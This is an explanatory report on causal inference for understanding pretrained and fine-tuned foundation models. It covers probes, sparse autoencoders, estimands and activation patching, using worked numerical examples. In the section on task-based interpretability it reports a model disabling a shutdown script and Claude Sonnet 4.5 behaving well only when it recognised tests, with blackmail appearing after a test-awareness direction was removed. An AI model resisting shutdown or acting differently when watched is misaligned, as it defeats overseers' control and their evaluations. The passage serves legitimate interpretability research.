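# Causal inference for understanding pretrained and fine-tuned foundation models

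## The ideas needed from causal inference and from foundation models

Causal inference is the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect, such as how a drug affects a patient's health or how a higher price affects sales. A foundation model is a large neural network that developers train on broad data, such as text from across the internet, and then use for many different purposes, with or without further training. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on foundation models. Developers choose the training data and procedure, but they do not write the rules by which the finished model turns an input into an output, so finding out why it behaves as it does takes experiments or measurements. Why a model behaves as it does is a causal question, and statisticians have spent about a century working out when data can answer such questions.

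### Treatments and potential outcomes

The treatment is whatever somebody changes, and the outcome is what somebody measures afterwards. Each patient, article or prompt that could receive the treatment is a unit. The usual notation goes back to Jerzy Neyman's work on experiments in the 1920s, and Donald Rubin later extended it to data from outside experiments, as Cinelli, Feller and colleagues (2025) recount in *Challenges in Statistics*. In this notation, every unit has two potential outcomes: Y(1), the outcome with the treatment, and Y(0), the outcome without it. The effect on that unit is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe this difference, because a unit either gets the treatment or does not, so only one of its potential outcomes happens. The statistician Paul Holland named this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

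Researchers therefore estimate average effects. The average treatment effect, or ATE, is E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where E is the mean over a population. The conditional average treatment effect, or CATE, is the mean among units that share characteristics x, E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x], such as the average effect of a drug among women over sixty. A drug that helps half the patients and harms the other half can have an ATE near zero, and CATEs can reveal those opposing effects.

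Comparing treated with untreated units gives the ATE only if the two groups are alike in other respects. Often they differ because of a confounder, a variable that influences both treatment and outcome. *Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026) gives a textbook example of a misleading association. European regions with more storks also have higher birth rates, so a statistical model could predict births from storks fairly well, but importing storks would not raise the birth rate.

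### Pictures and shares: a worked example

Suppose a news site has published 100 articles about sport and 100 about politics. Its editor wants to know whether a picture makes readers share an article more. The picture is the treatment and the number of shares is the outcome.

| Topic | Articles with a picture | Mean shares | Articles without | Mean shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | 80 | 12 | 20 | 10 |
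| Politics | 20 | 6 | 80 | 4 |
| All | 100 | 10.8 | 100 | 5.2 |

The illustrated articles average (80 × 12 + 20 × 6) / 100 = 10.8 shares and the others average (20 × 10 + 80 × 4) / 100 = 5.2, a raw difference of 5.6. Within each topic, sport or politics, the difference is only 2. Topic is a confounder because sport articles are more likely to have pictures and readers share them more even without pictures. The other 3.6 shares come from comparing a group of mostly sport articles with a group of mostly politics articles.

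The raw difference answers a question about seeing, and the editor's question is about doing. E[Y | T = 1] is the mean among articles that happened to carry a picture, 10.8. E[Y | do(T = 1)] is the mean there would be if the editor put a picture on every article, where do() marks a value that somebody sets from outside. To get it from the table, take the mean within each topic and weight it by that topic's share of all the articles:

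E[Y | do(T = t)] = Σₓ E[Y | T = t, X = x] · P(X = x)

The average is 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 6 = 9 if every article has pictures and 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 if none do, so the ATE is 2. The raw means differ only in their weights, which for sport were 0.8 among the illustrated articles and 0.2 among the rest. Statisticians call the corrected calculation backdoor adjustment.

It works under conditions that Stith and colleagues set out. Positivity, or overlap, requires that every kind of unit could have been either treated or untreated. If the editor had illustrated all 100 sport articles, the table would have no figure for sport articles without a picture, and more data of the same sort would not supply one. The treatment must also be a single well-defined thing. A photograph on one article and a bar chart on another may not count as the same treatment. Finally, one unit's treatment must not affect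 another's outcome, as it would if an illustrated article drew readers away from its neighbours.

Ignorability is the condition that causes the most trouble. It requires that, among articles on the same topic, the choice of which to illustrate has nothing to do with how many shares they would have got anyway. Suppose pictures have no effect, but editors tend to illustrate big stories, which violates ignorability. A major sport story gets 14 shares and a minor one gets 9. If 48 of the 80 illustrated sport articles are major stories, but only 4 of the 20 others are, the means are 12 and 10, as in the table. The politics means also match if major stories get 8 shares, minor ones get 3, and the proportions are the same. The table is therefore consistent with both a true effect of 2 and a true effect of 0.

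An effect is identifiable when the data and the assumptions together are consistent with only one value for it. Here identification depends on the assumption of ignorability, and a million more articles would not remove the need for it. An experiment would, because if the editor tosses a coin to decide whether each article gets a picture, big stories are as likely to go without one as small stories.

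### Association, intervention and counterfactual

*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) sorts questions into three levels. Association, written P(y | x), concerns how variables are related, such as how likely a disease is given a symptom, or how many shares to expect for an article with a picture. Intervention, written P(y | do(x)), concerns what happens if somebody acts, such as whether taking aspirin will cure a headache. A counterfactual concerns one case that has already occurred, such as whether aspirin stopped a particular headache. It is written P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that the outcome would have been y under treatment x, given that the treatment was in fact x′ and the outcome was y′.

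Knowledge of one level does not in general settle questions at a higher one. The news site example showed this for association and intervention, and the same is true of intervention and counterfactuals, even with a perfect experiment. Suppose the editor tosses a coin for each of thousands of articles to decide whether it runs with a picture, and records only whether it becomes a hit. Half of the articles with a picture become hits, and so do half of those without. Pictures may make no difference to any article, or they may turn every would-be flop into a hit and every would-be hit into a flop. Both possibilities would produce the same experimental figures. But an article that ran without a picture and flopped would still have flopped with a picture in the first case, and would have been a hit in the second.

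The ATE depends only on the separate distributions of Y(1) and Y(0) over articles. The counterfactual also depends on how Y(1) and Y(0) pair up within each article, which no experiment measures. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) restates the three levels in these terms. Bareinboim and colleagues published the general result behind this example, the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, in 2022. As *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) presents it, two causal systems that agree on everything at a lower level can still disagree at a higher one.

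### Pretraining and fine-tuning

The term "foundation model" comes from *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), which defines it as any model "trained on broad data (generally using self-supervision at scale)" that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. In self-supervised training, the prediction targets come from the data itself. For a language model, the training program has the network predict the next word of a text, then adjusts the network's weights to make the correct word more likely. The weights are the numbers that determine how the network responds to any input; GPT-3, one of the paper's examples, has 175 billion of them. This training stage is called pretraining, and it produces the base model.

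Fine-tuning changes the base model's weights by training it further, on narrower data or with feedback. It can work with fairly few labelled examples, as *Foundation models in brief* (2022) explains. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes two common stages for chat assistants. Developers first train the model on carefully chosen pairs of prompts and responses. Annotators then compare alternative responses to a prompt, and further training shifts the model towards the kind they prefer. A fine-tuned model inherits the base model's limitations and biases, as *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) stresses, so a fault in an assistant may predate its fine-tuning.

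A user can also steer a model by putting instructions and examples in the prompt, which changes the input but not the weights. Changing the prompt and fine-tuning the model are therefore different treatments, even when they lead to the same answer.

### Activations, embeddings, probes and sparse autoencoders

A foundation model computes in layers. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) writes the input as a⁽⁰⁾ and each later layer as a function of the one before, a⁽ˡ⁾ = f⁽ˡ⁾(a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾), with the last layer producing the output. The numbers in a⁽ˡ⁾ are the activations of layer l. They vary with the input, whereas the weights are fixed after training. An embedding is a vector, taken from the activations, that represents a whole text or image. For a text, engineers often average a late layer's activations over all the words. Texts with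 similar content tend to have similar embeddings.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some property from activations. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say this work was at its height in 2016–2019, when many studies asked whether a layer's activations held information about, for example, syntactic categories or sentence length. A probe's accuracy measures only an association between the activations and the property. Suppose a probe predicts from one layer whether a chat model will refuse a request. Joshi and colleagues note that an earlier layer may encode another concept that affects both that layer's activations and the refusal. That concept would be a confounder inside the network, like topic in the news site example.

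Single activations are hard to interpret because one of them may respond to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that rewrites a layer's activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

x ≈ x̂ = Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ

Each direction dⱼ is a feature, and zⱼ is its strength, which is zero for most features on any given input. In the standard version, training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second pushes most of the strengths to zero. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on a layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, with 73,728 features, or 32 for every activation in the layer. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to one concept the model uses.

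Their results give reason for caution about SAEs. In one test, they built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, and checked how many each SAE found. All four SAE designs reconstructed the data fairly well, accounting for 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the best recovered 43%. Most of the features they recovered were among the most common. In another test, on real language models, they kept parts of the SAE at or near random values throughout training. These SAEs scored about as well as normal ones on the usual measures, with 0.87 against 0.90 for how interpretable the features look and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour.

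The "close to random" restriction is looser than it sounds. One of the baselines required each direction to keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its random starting point, but such a direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 with another direction learned in training. The result shows that a good score on these measures is weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features. Because the baseline's directions can still reflect training, the result does not show that SAE features are arbitrary.

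Probes and SAEs can be used to check each other. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) studies a model that had to answer true or false. It breaks the model's activations down into SAE features and ranks them twice, once by how closely they match a probe's weights and once by how strongly the model's preference for "true" over "false" responds to them. Disturbing features that mattered only to the probe changed the probe's prediction but not the model's answer. Some features influenced both. What a probe can find in the activations may therefore overlap with what drives the output, but the probe's weights do not show where they overlap.

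### Four kinds of work that share the word "causal"

*Causality and Large Models* (2024), a workshop at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, divided the field into causality in, for, with and of large models. A slightly different division, by what serves as treatment and outcome, is more useful here.

Some research explains a model by intervening on it. The treatment might be a set of training documents, a round of fine-tuning, a word in the prompt or an activation in the twelfth layer, and the outcome is something the model does. These researchers have an advantage over epidemiologists because they can copy the model and run it again with one thing changed, but they have been less careful about stating their assumptions. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) reviewed ten hand-picked papers on the internal workings of models. None had a section on the assumptions its causal claims needed,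 though six discussed some of them in passing. Their follow-up on thirty more papers adds little on this point because the coders worked from titles and abstracts, where nobody would expect such a section.

In a second body of work, researchers use the model only as a tool for estimating effects in the outside world. If nobody had recorded which articles were about sport, the editor could compute an embedding of each text and adjust for that instead of topic. Cinelli and colleagues list texts as confounders, as treatments (for example, in studies of which wording of a message persuades people) and as outcomes, and note that researchers now do the same with images. The embedding needs to keep the information that confounds the comparison, but for this purpose it hardly matters whether it matches the model's own "concepts".

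Most of the following sections cover these two uses. One later section covers what their developers call causal foundation models, which are networks pretrained to estimate treatment effects from tabular data.

A separate literature tests whether language models can themselves reason about causes, and this report covers it only briefly. These tests treat causal knowledge as something a model may or may not have. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025), for instance, starts at the level of association and compares what models state about populations with large surveys; the models' figures were consistently and substantially wrong. Frauen and colleagues distinguish such tests from their own subject, developers' use of causal methods. Their main example has the same structure as the pictures and shares example. A company's software sends hard questions to its larger model and easy ones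 to a smaller one, which makes the larger model look worse in the logs than it is. Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2025), in *Causality Is Key to Understand and Balance Multiple Goals in Trustworthy ML*, argue for using causal methods more broadly, to ease conflicts between aims such as privacy and accuracy. Later sections draw on such work where it helps establish what a choice of training data or a round of fine-tuning did to a model.

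## Turning a question about a model into a causal question

Suppose a language model is given a film review and then completes the sentence "Overall, the film was". Does the model use the review's sentiment to choose the next word? This could mean asking whether sentiment can be read from the model's activations, whether changing the sentiment would change the completion on average, or whether the sentiment determined the completion for one particular review. These questions can have different answers, and each needs different evidence. An estimand is the exact quantity that would answer the question, and Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers who study the inside of models should state theirs before making any claims.

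### Writing down the estimand

To turn a loose question about a model into an estimand, a researcher has to choose the unit, the treatment, the outcome measure, the population of prompts and what to hold fixed.

Suppose the researcher has found a direction in layer 12's activations along which positive and negative reviews differ. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) describes experiments on such a direction. The treatment sets the activation vector's component along that direction to its average over negative reviews. The unit is a prompt made up of one review followed by the unfinished sentence. The weights, the text and the rest of the layer-12 vector stay fixed, while the activations in later layers change with the edit.

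For the outcome, the researcher can use the model's logits, the scores it gives to every possible next word before it converts them into probabilities. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities:

Y = logit("great") − logit("terrible") = ln [P("great") / P("terrible")]

The population here is 500 positive film reviews, and the figures are invented.

| Kind of review | Reviews | Mean Y without the edit | Mean Y with the edit | Change |
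|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain praise ("a superb film") | 400 | 3.0 | 0.5 | −2.5 |
| Praise by negation ("never a dull moment") | 100 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| All | 500 | 2.8 | 0.8 | −2.0 |

The average effect on Y is −2.0, which divides the odds of "great" against "terrible" by about 7.4. If the researcher had instead recorded which of the two words scores higher, and every review behaved like the mean of its row, the effect would be zero, because "great" still scores higher in both rows after the edit. Two researchers could therefore run the same experiment and report different results, one a large effect and the other no effect, and both would be right about their own estimand.

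The answer also depends on the population of reviews. If half of them praised the film by negation, the average would be −1.25. The measured effect also depends on what the researcher holds fixed, because freezing some of the later layers at their original values would leave only the part of the effect that bypasses those layers.

### Where the treatment can enter

Joshi and colleagues say a researcher can intervene on a model's inputs, weights, activations, and representations computed from activations (such as SAE features). A researcher can also intervene on training data, which shapes the weights. The table groups representations with activations and gives one well-formed question for each place to intervene.

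| Place | Treatment | Unit | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Leave film reviews out of the fine-tuning data | A trained model | Over repeated training runs, how much lower is the mean accuracy at telling positive from negative reviews? |
| Weights | Return layer 12's weights to their values in the base model | A prompt | How much does Y change on average over positive film reviews? |
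| Input | Replace "superb" with "dreadful" | A prompt | How much does Y change on average over reviews that contain "superb"? |
| Activations | Set the sentiment component at layer 12 to its average over negative reviews | A prompt | How much does Y change on average over positive film reviews? |

These treatments can have different effects, even though each could be described as "removing sentiment". Leaving reviews out of the fine-tuning data might change nothing because the base model was already pretrained on many reviews, while the activation edit could still have a large effect on the same model. Swapping a word changes everything the model computes from that word, including how formal the review sounds. A weight edit applies to every prompt until it is reversed, whereas an activation edit lasts for one run.

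Defining the unit takes the most care when the treatment is a choice of training data, because each unit is then a whole trained model. If a researcher trains one model with the reviews and one without, then tests both on a million prompts, the experiment still has only two units, each measured very precisely. Models trained on identical data can differ because of their random starting weights, so estimating the effect of the data requires several models trained with the reviews and several without. When a model picks its words at random according to their probabilities, the unit can also be a single run, since one prompt can produce many different completions.

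### Sentiment at three levels

At the level of association, the researcher trains a probe g on layer-12 activations to predict each review's label c, positive or negative. The estimand is the probe's accuracy over a population of reviews:

P(g(a⁽¹²⁾) = c)

Joshi and colleagues imagine a probe that reads sentiment from layer 12 with 92% accuracy on held-out reviews. This result would support the claim that sentiment is linearly decodable from layer 12, but not that layer 12 computes sentiment or that the model uses it there, since a probe measures only an association. The accuracy also depends partly on the probe. As Joshi and colleagues recount, John Hewitt and Percy Liang showed in 2019 that probes can learn randomly assigned labels, and Yanai Elazar and colleagues found in 2021 that how accurately a property could be read from a model did not correlate with its importance to the model's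 task.

At the level of intervention, the researcher makes the edit and averages the change. Writing h for the sentiment component and h̃ for its new value, the estimand is

E[Y(do(h = h̃), x) − Y(x)]

with the mean taken over reviews x. In the example it is −2.0. This supports a claim about what the edit does, on average, to positive film reviews. "This direction is the model's sentiment mechanism" claims much more. The reviews that praise by negation did not respond at all, so the model must have some other route from those words to "great". The direction may also carry something that merely accompanies sentiment, such as enthusiasm. Joshi and colleagues call what such an experiment finds a "control handle", and they reserve talk of the model representing a concept for cases with further evidence, for instance that the effect is specific to the concept and carries over to other kinds of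 text.

At the counterfactual level, suppose the model read a particular review x₀, "There is never a dull moment", had the value h₀ at layer 12, and gave the outcome y₀, with "great" ahead. The estimand is the value Y would have had in that same run under the edit:

Y(h ← h̃)(x₀), given x₀, h₀ and y₀

If this review behaves like its row in the table, the answer is 2.0, and "great" would still have won. The average effect of −2.0 would have been a poor guide to this case. Pearl's method for such questions is to infer from the observed run whatever else determined its outcome, make the change, and recompute the outcome with those other factors held fixed. Even a correct answer applies only to that run. For a language model, engineers can reuse the random numbers behind a completion, but Joshi and colleagues hold that the method also requires a structural model of what stays fixed.

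### Identifiability and equivalence classes

Evidence at the right level may still fit several hypotheses. Joshi and colleagues use the term equivalence class for a set of hypotheses that the available tests cannot distinguish. An estimand is identifiable up to an equivalence class if it has the same value for every hypothesis in the class and different values for different classes. Researchers can then estimate it to find the right class, but not the right hypothesis within that class. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which can be distinguished with a magnet but not by looking at them or weighing them.

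In the sentiment example, the layer-12 direction might represent approval of the film or enthusiastic language. If every positive review in the population is enthusiastic and every negative one is flat, both hypotheses predict the same effect of −2.0. We can therefore identify the effect of the edit without knowing which of the two the direction represents. As with the pictures and shares, more reviews of the same kind would not help, but calm positive reviews and excited negative ones might.

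*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested how large these classes can get, using networks small enough to search completely. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. A network can build XOR from simpler steps in more than one way. It could check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, or it could check separately for each of the two input combinations that make XOR true.

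One study searched for explanations of small neural networks in two ways. First, the researchers listed every circuit, meaning every sub-network that connects inputs to outputs, and kept those that reproduced the full network's answers without error. Many circuits passed, and a single circuit often had several consistent interpretations. Second, they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps, even when the researchers changed those steps. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, each in several places. The networks were tiny and the tasks were logical functions, so we can't infer from this result how many rival explanations a large language model has. But it shows that two incompatible explanations can both score perfectly on the field's usual tests. Nobody can list all the rivals in a large model, so a researcher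 who finds one good circuit there has little idea how many others exist.

### Why reconstruction cannot fix the meaning of a feature

Sparse autoencoders have an identification problem that a little algebra makes clear. Write r for the encoder, which turns an activation vector x into feature strengths, and q for the decoder, which turns the strengths back into an approximation of x. The reconstruction error is then ‖x − q(r(x))‖². Now take any invertible transformation m of the strengths. Apply its inverse after the encoder and m itself before the decoder:

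q(m(m⁻¹(r(x)))) = q(r(x))

The reconstruction of each input is unchanged, and so is the error. But the feature strengths are now m⁻¹(r(x)), which may mix features that used to be separate. If the autoencoder can express both versions, we can't use reconstruction error to choose between them.

For example, let d₁ and d₂ be perpendicular directions of length 1, where d₁ stands for positive sentiment and d₂ for comedy. An autoencoder could represent a review as z₁d₁ + z₂d₂. It could also use the directions (d₁ + d₂)/√2 and (d₁ − d₂)/√2, with strengths (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2. The reconstruction is still z₁d₁ + z₂d₂, but each feature in the second version blends sentiment with comedy.

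The sparsity penalty can determine whether training favours separate or blended features. Consider a positive review of a film that is not a comedy, with strengths (3, 0). The penalty adds up the strengths, which gives 3 for the separate features and about 2.1 + 2.1 = 4.2 for the blended ones, so training favours the separate features. But suppose the training reviews praise every comedy and no other films. The two concepts then always appear together, with strengths such as (3, 3). The penalty is 6 for the separate features but only about 4.2 for the blended ones, which have strengths of about 4.2 and 0, so training favours the blended features.

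The remixing argument therefore applies fully when reconstruction is the only objective. Requiring sparsity rules out some of the alternative solutions but doesn't guarantee finding the right one. Joshi and colleagues likewise call sparsity a useful bias that does not secure identification. Variation in the data can secure it. They describe a method that trains on pairs of texts that differ in some concepts. If the concepts vary independently enough, the method provably recovers them up to their order and scale, but if sentiment and topic always change together, it recovers a mixture of the two. Even a uniquely recovered feature may play no part in the model's computation, so the researcher still has to intervene on it to test whether it does.

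Real sparse autoencoders do learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained them on the same model and data and changed only the random seed that set their starting weights. Autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on one part of Meta's open model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features across seeds. Autoencoders with the penalty described above were more stable than a popular newer type that keeps a fixed number of the strongest features. Some of the disagreement may come from training runs that stop at solutions of slightly different quality, so it does not directly prove that exact ties occur. But a researcher who trains only one autoencoder and names a feature in it usually cannot say whether a second one would contain that feature.

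*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) separates the features that recur across autoencoders trained with different seeds from those that do not. The recurring features carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and for the model's predictions. The others tend to respond to rare surface details of the text, but they fall within subspaces that do recur. In the sentiment and comedy example, this would mean that every autoencoder learns the plane containing d₁ and d₂ but each learns different axes within it, so only the plane is identifiable.

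How precisely a model's features must be separated depends on the use. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a linear classifier needs very little separation, since it can predict sentiment as well from a mixed pair of features as from a separate sentiment feature. Steering, which adds a direction to the activations to push the output one way, may need only the right subspace for the concept. Editing one fact without changing related ones requires the individual features.

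### Claims that admit more than the evidence supports

Joshi and colleagues tried to measure how often published claims go beyond their evidence. Their pilot study, published with their paper in February 2026, covered 186 claims from 50 papers on how models work internally. They rated each claim's method and wording separately on a scale from 1 (association) to 3 (counterfactual), and the score was the gap between the two ratings. A claim that a model "encodes" sentiment (level 3) scored 2 if it was based on training a probe (level 1). A claim to have found "the circuit" (level 3) scored 1 if it was based on editing activations (level 2).

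Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 99 (53.5%) had a gap, which was one level for 76 claims and two levels for 23. The 95% confidence interval is wide, roughly 44% to 63%, because several claims came from each paper. The papers were also not a random sample.

Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, extracted and scored the claims under human oversight. People defined the levels and reviewed worked examples. The team also had 43 of the claims checked against the original papers, and 84% of those needed no correction. Seven language models, including Opus 4.5, then scored all the claims again from the same instructions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.66 for the method and 0.56 for the wording. Agreement on the wording was therefore below 0.6, the threshold the team had set in advance for substantial agreement. DeepSeek V3 found a gap in 34% of claims and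 Mistral Large in 66%. Opus 4.5 found one in only 42% when it worked from a fixed prompt.

The result depends heavily on the scoring of a few words. The scoring instructions put "encodes" at level 3, but Joshi and colleagues' checklist for authors treats "X encodes Y" as a claim of association, so an author could follow the checklist and still receive the maximum gap. The instructions also gave "may encode" the same score as "encodes". When the team stopped counting gaps that rested only on a conventional verb or on "the" before "circuit", the share fell to 47.0%. They rightly present the result as a measure of how readers could misread the claims, and warn against using it as evidence that the findings are unreliable. Roughly half of these claims are open to a stronger reading than their methods support, but the estimate is too imprecise for the decimal place to mean much.

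Human judges also struggle with this sort of coding. In the audit by Lin and Liu, two people who coded thirty papers agreed only 57% of the time on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, or 0.26 on a similar scale from chance to perfect agreement. When Lin and Liu read ten papers more closely, they found that eight treated a good test score, at least in part, as support for a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions that this support depends on. They object that "Validation is not identification." They want authors to say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy and assumptions behind it, test at least one assumption, and explain what would change if that assumption failed. For the sentiment edit, an author might report an average fall of 2.0 over positive film reviews, add that the direction may carry enthusiasm instead of approval, and test that possibility on calm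 praise.

### Is success on a task enough?

Some researchers doubt that this is worth the effort. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind explained why their team had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. They now choose a "North Star", a meaningful goal such as stopping models from acting differently when they are being tested, and then a "proxy task", an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal. A proxy task is good if success on it would convince the researcher that the goal is closer.

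The team's case rests largely on their own work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They spent much of 2024 improving SAEs and measured progress by reconstruction error and sparsity. They say they learned little from this, because nobody knew what a lower but still substantial error implied about what SAEs could do. They learned more from testing SAEs on tasks. For instance, they had predicted that probes built on a few SAE features would work better on unfamiliar data, which turned out to be mostly false. They still consider SAEs useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

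They do not reject causal experiments either. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. They added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, and the model then always complied. This is an intervention on the input with a clear treatment and outcome, and it took almost no effort. The result rules out the possibility that the model resists shutdown regardless of instructions, but the model could still have a mild preference for continuing that a firm order overrides. Someone who only wants a prompt that works does not need to know whether confusion or such a preference caused the behaviour.

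Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy is evidence about the real goal only if it rules out other internal explanations that would pass the proxy but fail the goal. In their view, this is already an identifiability requirement, even if nobody calls it that. They too cite the failure of SAE probes on unfamiliar data, and argue that the training data did not determine which features should carry over. Google DeepMind's team accepts part of this argument, warning that a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", would do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception.

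The pragmatists are right that the way to find out whether a method is useful is to try it on the task. Such tests exposed the weakness of SAE probes, and the explanation from identifiability came afterwards. Joshi and colleagues concede that they have not yet shown that their framework predicts such failures in advance. The conditions in their theorems are also hard to check in a large model. Someone who wants to shift the tone of completions after film reviews needs little evidence beyond a good test on film reviews.

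Their reply is stronger when the real goal is something the researcher cannot test, as the pragmatists' leading example shows. Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests had fallen to 0%, because it had become better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. When researchers subtracted from its activations a direction linked to awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. They had made the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. Several other directions also stopped the model from mentioning tests, and so succeeded equally by that proxy, but they did not make it resort to blackmail as the chosen one did. The edit may have revealed how the model acts when it believes a situation is real, or it may itself have caused some of the bad behaviour, a difficulty that Google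 DeepMind's team also raises. Repeating the same test would not show which explanation is right, but subtracting unrelated directions of the same size would show how much misbehaviour such edits cause by themselves.

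## Changing activations and measuring the effect on the output

One way to change a model's activations during a run is to subtract a direction from them, as in the experiment on test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Activation patching, which is more common, replaces an activation in one run with its value from another. Most claims about circuits, the sets of components and connections that produce a given behaviour, rely on some form of patching.

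### Activation patching step by step

The method needs two similar prompts that lead to different answers. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses "The Eiffel Tower is in", which a language model completes with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". The model splits each prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes an activation vector for every token at every layer. The outcome is Y = logit("Paris") − logit("Rome"). The figures are invented.

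1. In the clean run, the model processes the Eiffel Tower prompt and the researcher saves its activations. Y is 4.0.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt. Y is −2.0.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one activation, say layer 8's vector at the last token of the landmark's name, with the value saved from the clean run. The later layers carry on from there as usual. Y is 2.5.

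The normalised effect is the share of the gap between the first two runs that the patch closes:

(Y_patched − Y_corrupted) / (Y_clean − Y_corrupted) = (2.5 + 2.0) / (4.0 + 2.0) = 0.75

A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean answer. Scores below 0 and above 1 also occur. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) uses the same formula with the correct answer's logit in place of a logit difference.

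Researchers usually repeat the patch at every layer and token to map where the difference between the prompts matters. Patching all the landmark's tokens before the first layer is the same as typing "Eiffel Tower", and patching the last token after the final layer copies the answer, so both always score 1. The scores in between are more informative. If the landmark's tokens stop mattering around layer 15 and the last token starts to matter there, then the model moves information about the landmark to the last token, where it predicts the next word, at roughly that layer.

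### Total, direct and indirect effects

The reasoning behind patching comes from causal mediation analysis, which separates a cause's direct effect from its indirect effects through other variables, called mediators. For example, a drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which also affects the disease. Aspirin is then a mediator. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann et al., 2020) applied this method to language models by treating neurons and other components as the mediators between input and output.

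Let x be the corrupted prompt, x′ the clean one, and M(x) the value a component takes on prompt x. Y(x, m) is the outcome when the prompt is x and the researcher sets the component to m. For one pair of prompts, the three effects are:

Total effect = Y(x′, M(x′)) − Y(x, M(x))

Natural direct effect = Y(x′, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x))

Natural indirect effect = Y(x, M(x′)) − Y(x, M(x))

Researchers average the total effect and the indirect effect separately over many pairs. In the example, the total effect is 4.0 + 2.0 = 6.0, and the indirect effect through the patched activation is 2.5 + 2.0 = 4.5. Dividing the indirect effect by the total effect gives the normalised effect of 0.75.

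Nobody can observe the mixed case Y(x, M(x′)) in a drug trial, because the patient would have to go without the drug and still take exactly as much aspirin as they would have taken on the drug. Researchers can observe it in a neural network, where it is the patched run.

Measuring the direct effect requires a second patch, which puts the corrupted value into the clean run. Suppose this gives Y = 1.0. The direct effect is then 1.0 + 2.0 = 3.0, and the direct and indirect effects add up to 7.5, more than the total of 6.0. This happens because the activation's effect depends on the rest of the run. Changing it from corrupted to clean raises Y by 4.5 when the rest is corrupted, but only by 3.0 when the rest is clean. Saying that this activation accounts for 75% of the effect is therefore imprecise, since the other activations could account for well over 25%.

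Vig and colleagues studied gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model assigned a probability of 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she", a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. They defined the total effect as the proportional change in this ratio, 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 93. The stereotype appears in the ratio of 0.14 for "nurse", while much of the total effect arises because "man" is male by definition.

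They then asked which components carried such effects. To test attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, they used sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people. In the smallest standard GPT-2, intervening on 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as intervening on all of them, and the first six of those were in layers 4 and 5. For single neurons, tested on sentences like the one about the nurse, the strongest effects were at the very start of the network. Where gender bias appeared in the model therefore depended on the components and sentences tested. The sum of the separate heads' effects was within about 11% of their joint effect. Vig and colleagues likewise found that direct and indirect effects roughly summed to the total, which they called surprising in a nonlinear model and which does not hold in general.

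### Ablation and steering

Ablation removes a component's contribution without using a second prompt. Zero ablation sets its activations to zero, and mean ablation sets them to their average over a dataset. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) slightly prefer mean ablation because zero has no special meaning for an activation. For example, if a component's output always lies between 5 and 7, setting it to zero is a drastic change.

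Both kinds of ablation remove all the information the component was carrying. In a sentence about the Colosseum, this could include the landmark, that the text is in English, and that it states a location. Patching lets the researcher choose which of these to change. For example, the researcher can change the landmark by patching in activations from a sentence about the Louvre, or the language by using an Italian sentence about the Colosseum. This is the main reason Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching over ablation in most situations.

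Steering adds a direction v to an activation vector h instead of replacing it:

h ← h + αv

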